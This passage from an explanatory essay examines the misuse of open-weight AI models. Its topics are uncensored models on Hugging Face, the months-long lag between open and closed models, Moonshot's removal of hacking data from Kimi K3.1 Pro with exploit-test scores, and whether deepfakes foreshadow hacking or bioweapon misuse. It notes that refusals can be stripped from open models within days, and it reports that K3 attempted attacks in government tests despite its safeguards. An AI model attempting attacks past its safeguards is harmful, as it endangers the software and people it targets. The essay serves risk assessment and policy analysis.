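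Hosting rules do little to slow hobbyists. According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face acts on uncensored models only when users report them, and it had flagged about 17% of those in their collection. New GitHub projects that use such models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to 140 to 188 a month in late 2025. This growth sped up months before the number of new models jumped. 10a Labs links the faster growth to a service that lets people install a model with a single command, so easy access seems to have mattered more than supply, as it did when Civitai opened.

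Casual users have fewer options. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. But Lin and colleagues found 52 web apps running uncensored models, one of which reportedly had more than 14,000 active users. AI Forensics' test of Hugging Face showed that image editing is much more open.

Closed models used to be better tools for criminals. *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, found that two of OpenAI's older closed models wrote malicious code and phishing messages better than two uncensored open ones. Closed models are still more capable overall, but their developers can watch for misuse and suspend accounts. Someone planning a serious crime therefore has a reason to wait for a good enough open model.

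### Two to six months behind

Open-weight models usually match closed ones within months. For each major open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a closed model first matched its score on a combined set of tests to when the open model's weights came out. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 95 days, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 130 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The gap for image models in 2022 was similar, with Stable Diffusion following DALL-E 2 by four months.

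Epoch AI uses a different combined score and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers may be tailoring open models' training to the public tests, which would make those models look closer to the frontier than they are.

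A combined score is also a poor guide to any one dangerous skill. Kimi K3 was about three months behind overall, but TechInformed reports that government evaluators gave it 41 tasks on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and it gained full control of the program on none of them. The strongest models in the comparison did so on 20 tasks on average.

The delay before an open model can be misused in a new way is the time open models take to catch up with closed ones, plus the time someone takes to remove the refusals. For hacking, catching up probably takes months and removing the refusals probably takes days. Software companies can use the closed model during those months to find and fix flaws in their software. People targeted by deepfakes can't protect themselves this way, because deepfakes don't depend on a flaw that the target could fix.

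### Moonshot's filter

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company didn't want the release to extend what freely available models can do. It measured the effect with its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

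| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the score by 57 points. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model fails twice as often as the unfiltered one, but it is still far better at hacking than K3.

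Filtering probably did so little because finding and exploiting a flaw is mostly programming, which Moonshot didn't filter out. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Another reason may be that the company filtered late. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as K3 with extensive further training, so the filtering probably didn't affect what K3 had already learned.

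Stable Diffusion 2 also kept most of the ability that Stability AI wanted to remove, but its filter made ordinary pictures worse, and most users stayed with version 1. Users of K3.1 Pro have no reason to go back to K3, since the new model is better at everything, including hacking.

Users can turn instead to DeepSeek's model, which scored 85.7% on the same test. Moonshot's cuts therefore kept the best available open score nearly five points lower than it would have been. That fits Moonshot's stated aim, but the benefit lasts only until another developer publishes a stronger model without such cuts.

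#### Could users put the hacking skill back?

Kimi K3 may have been an accidental test of a much stronger filter. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained it largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude, whose safety systems block advanced hacking requests, so K3 would have seen few examples of advanced hacking. A US official has accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's models this way. If this explanation is right, the shortage of examples held K3's score to a third, and Moonshot closed most of the gap within months by training the model further.

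Moonshot had the computers to do that, but most users don't. Teaching Stable Diffusion a face costs 25 cents, while further training of a model with 2.8 trillion weights takes at least a hundred times the hardware of a home computer. Filtering should therefore last longer in a very large language model than in an image model. Moonshot's figures don't show how much longer, because the company compared versions it had trained itself, not ones that outsiders had tried to restore.

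Refusals are a weaker protection. Government evaluators found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in tests, even though nobody had altered the model.

### Are deepfakes an early warning?

People disagree about whether the record of misuse of open image models should make us more worried about hacking and biological weapons. Kamachee and colleagues treat the spread of image models in 2022 as a precedent for video models, and the comparison has held up well. But sexual videos are the same kind of harm as sexual pictures, and many of the same people make them, so extending the precedent to other kinds of harm requires a much larger inference.

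Those who see image models as an early warning emphasise that people can cheaply remove the safeguards from any open model and that nobody can recall the copies. The response was also slow, with Civitai taking 33 months after Stable Diffusion's release to ban models that reproduce real people's likenesses. On the same timetable, a ban on a dangerous language model would come long after anyone who wanted a copy had one.

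Others reply that deepfakes are common because they are easy to make, and that serious attacks are rare for reasons that have little to do with software. Few people want to commit mass murder, and those who do need materials, skill and time. On this view, thousands of uncensored models show demand for uncensored chat, and their number is of almost no use in forecasting terrorism.

The reply is right about the counts, but it is weaker if it relies on the absence of a disaster so far. If each major open release had a 10% chance of eventually leading to a disaster, there would still be a 35% chance that ten releases led to none (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). A short record without disasters is therefore not enough to tell a small risk from a serious one, and the deepfake record doesn't help because it measures something else.

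Whether the pattern carries over depends largely on how much work the model leaves to a person. Image models leave almost none for a fake nude, so misuse grew with access. Hacking is moving in the same direction. Once an agent can find a flaw, write the attack and run it, unskilled people can launch attacks that used to require skill, and the history of image models becomes a better guide to hacking misuse. The $1,000 attacks on Firefox suggest that part of this has already happened, although researchers ran them and a criminal would still have to get victims to open something.

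Evidence from deepfakes is least informative about biological weapons, because a language model can't do the physical laboratory work. Testing whether people with a model get further than people without one would provide better evidence, because it directly measures the marginal risk of an open release.

Small obstacles may also deter casual deepfake makers, but someone determined enough to plan a mass attack, a much rarer harm, won't give up because a model is awkward to install. A filter like Moonshot's could still help against such an attacker if it removed knowledge they couldn't easily get elsewhere, but it would have to remove far more than a sixth of what the training added.
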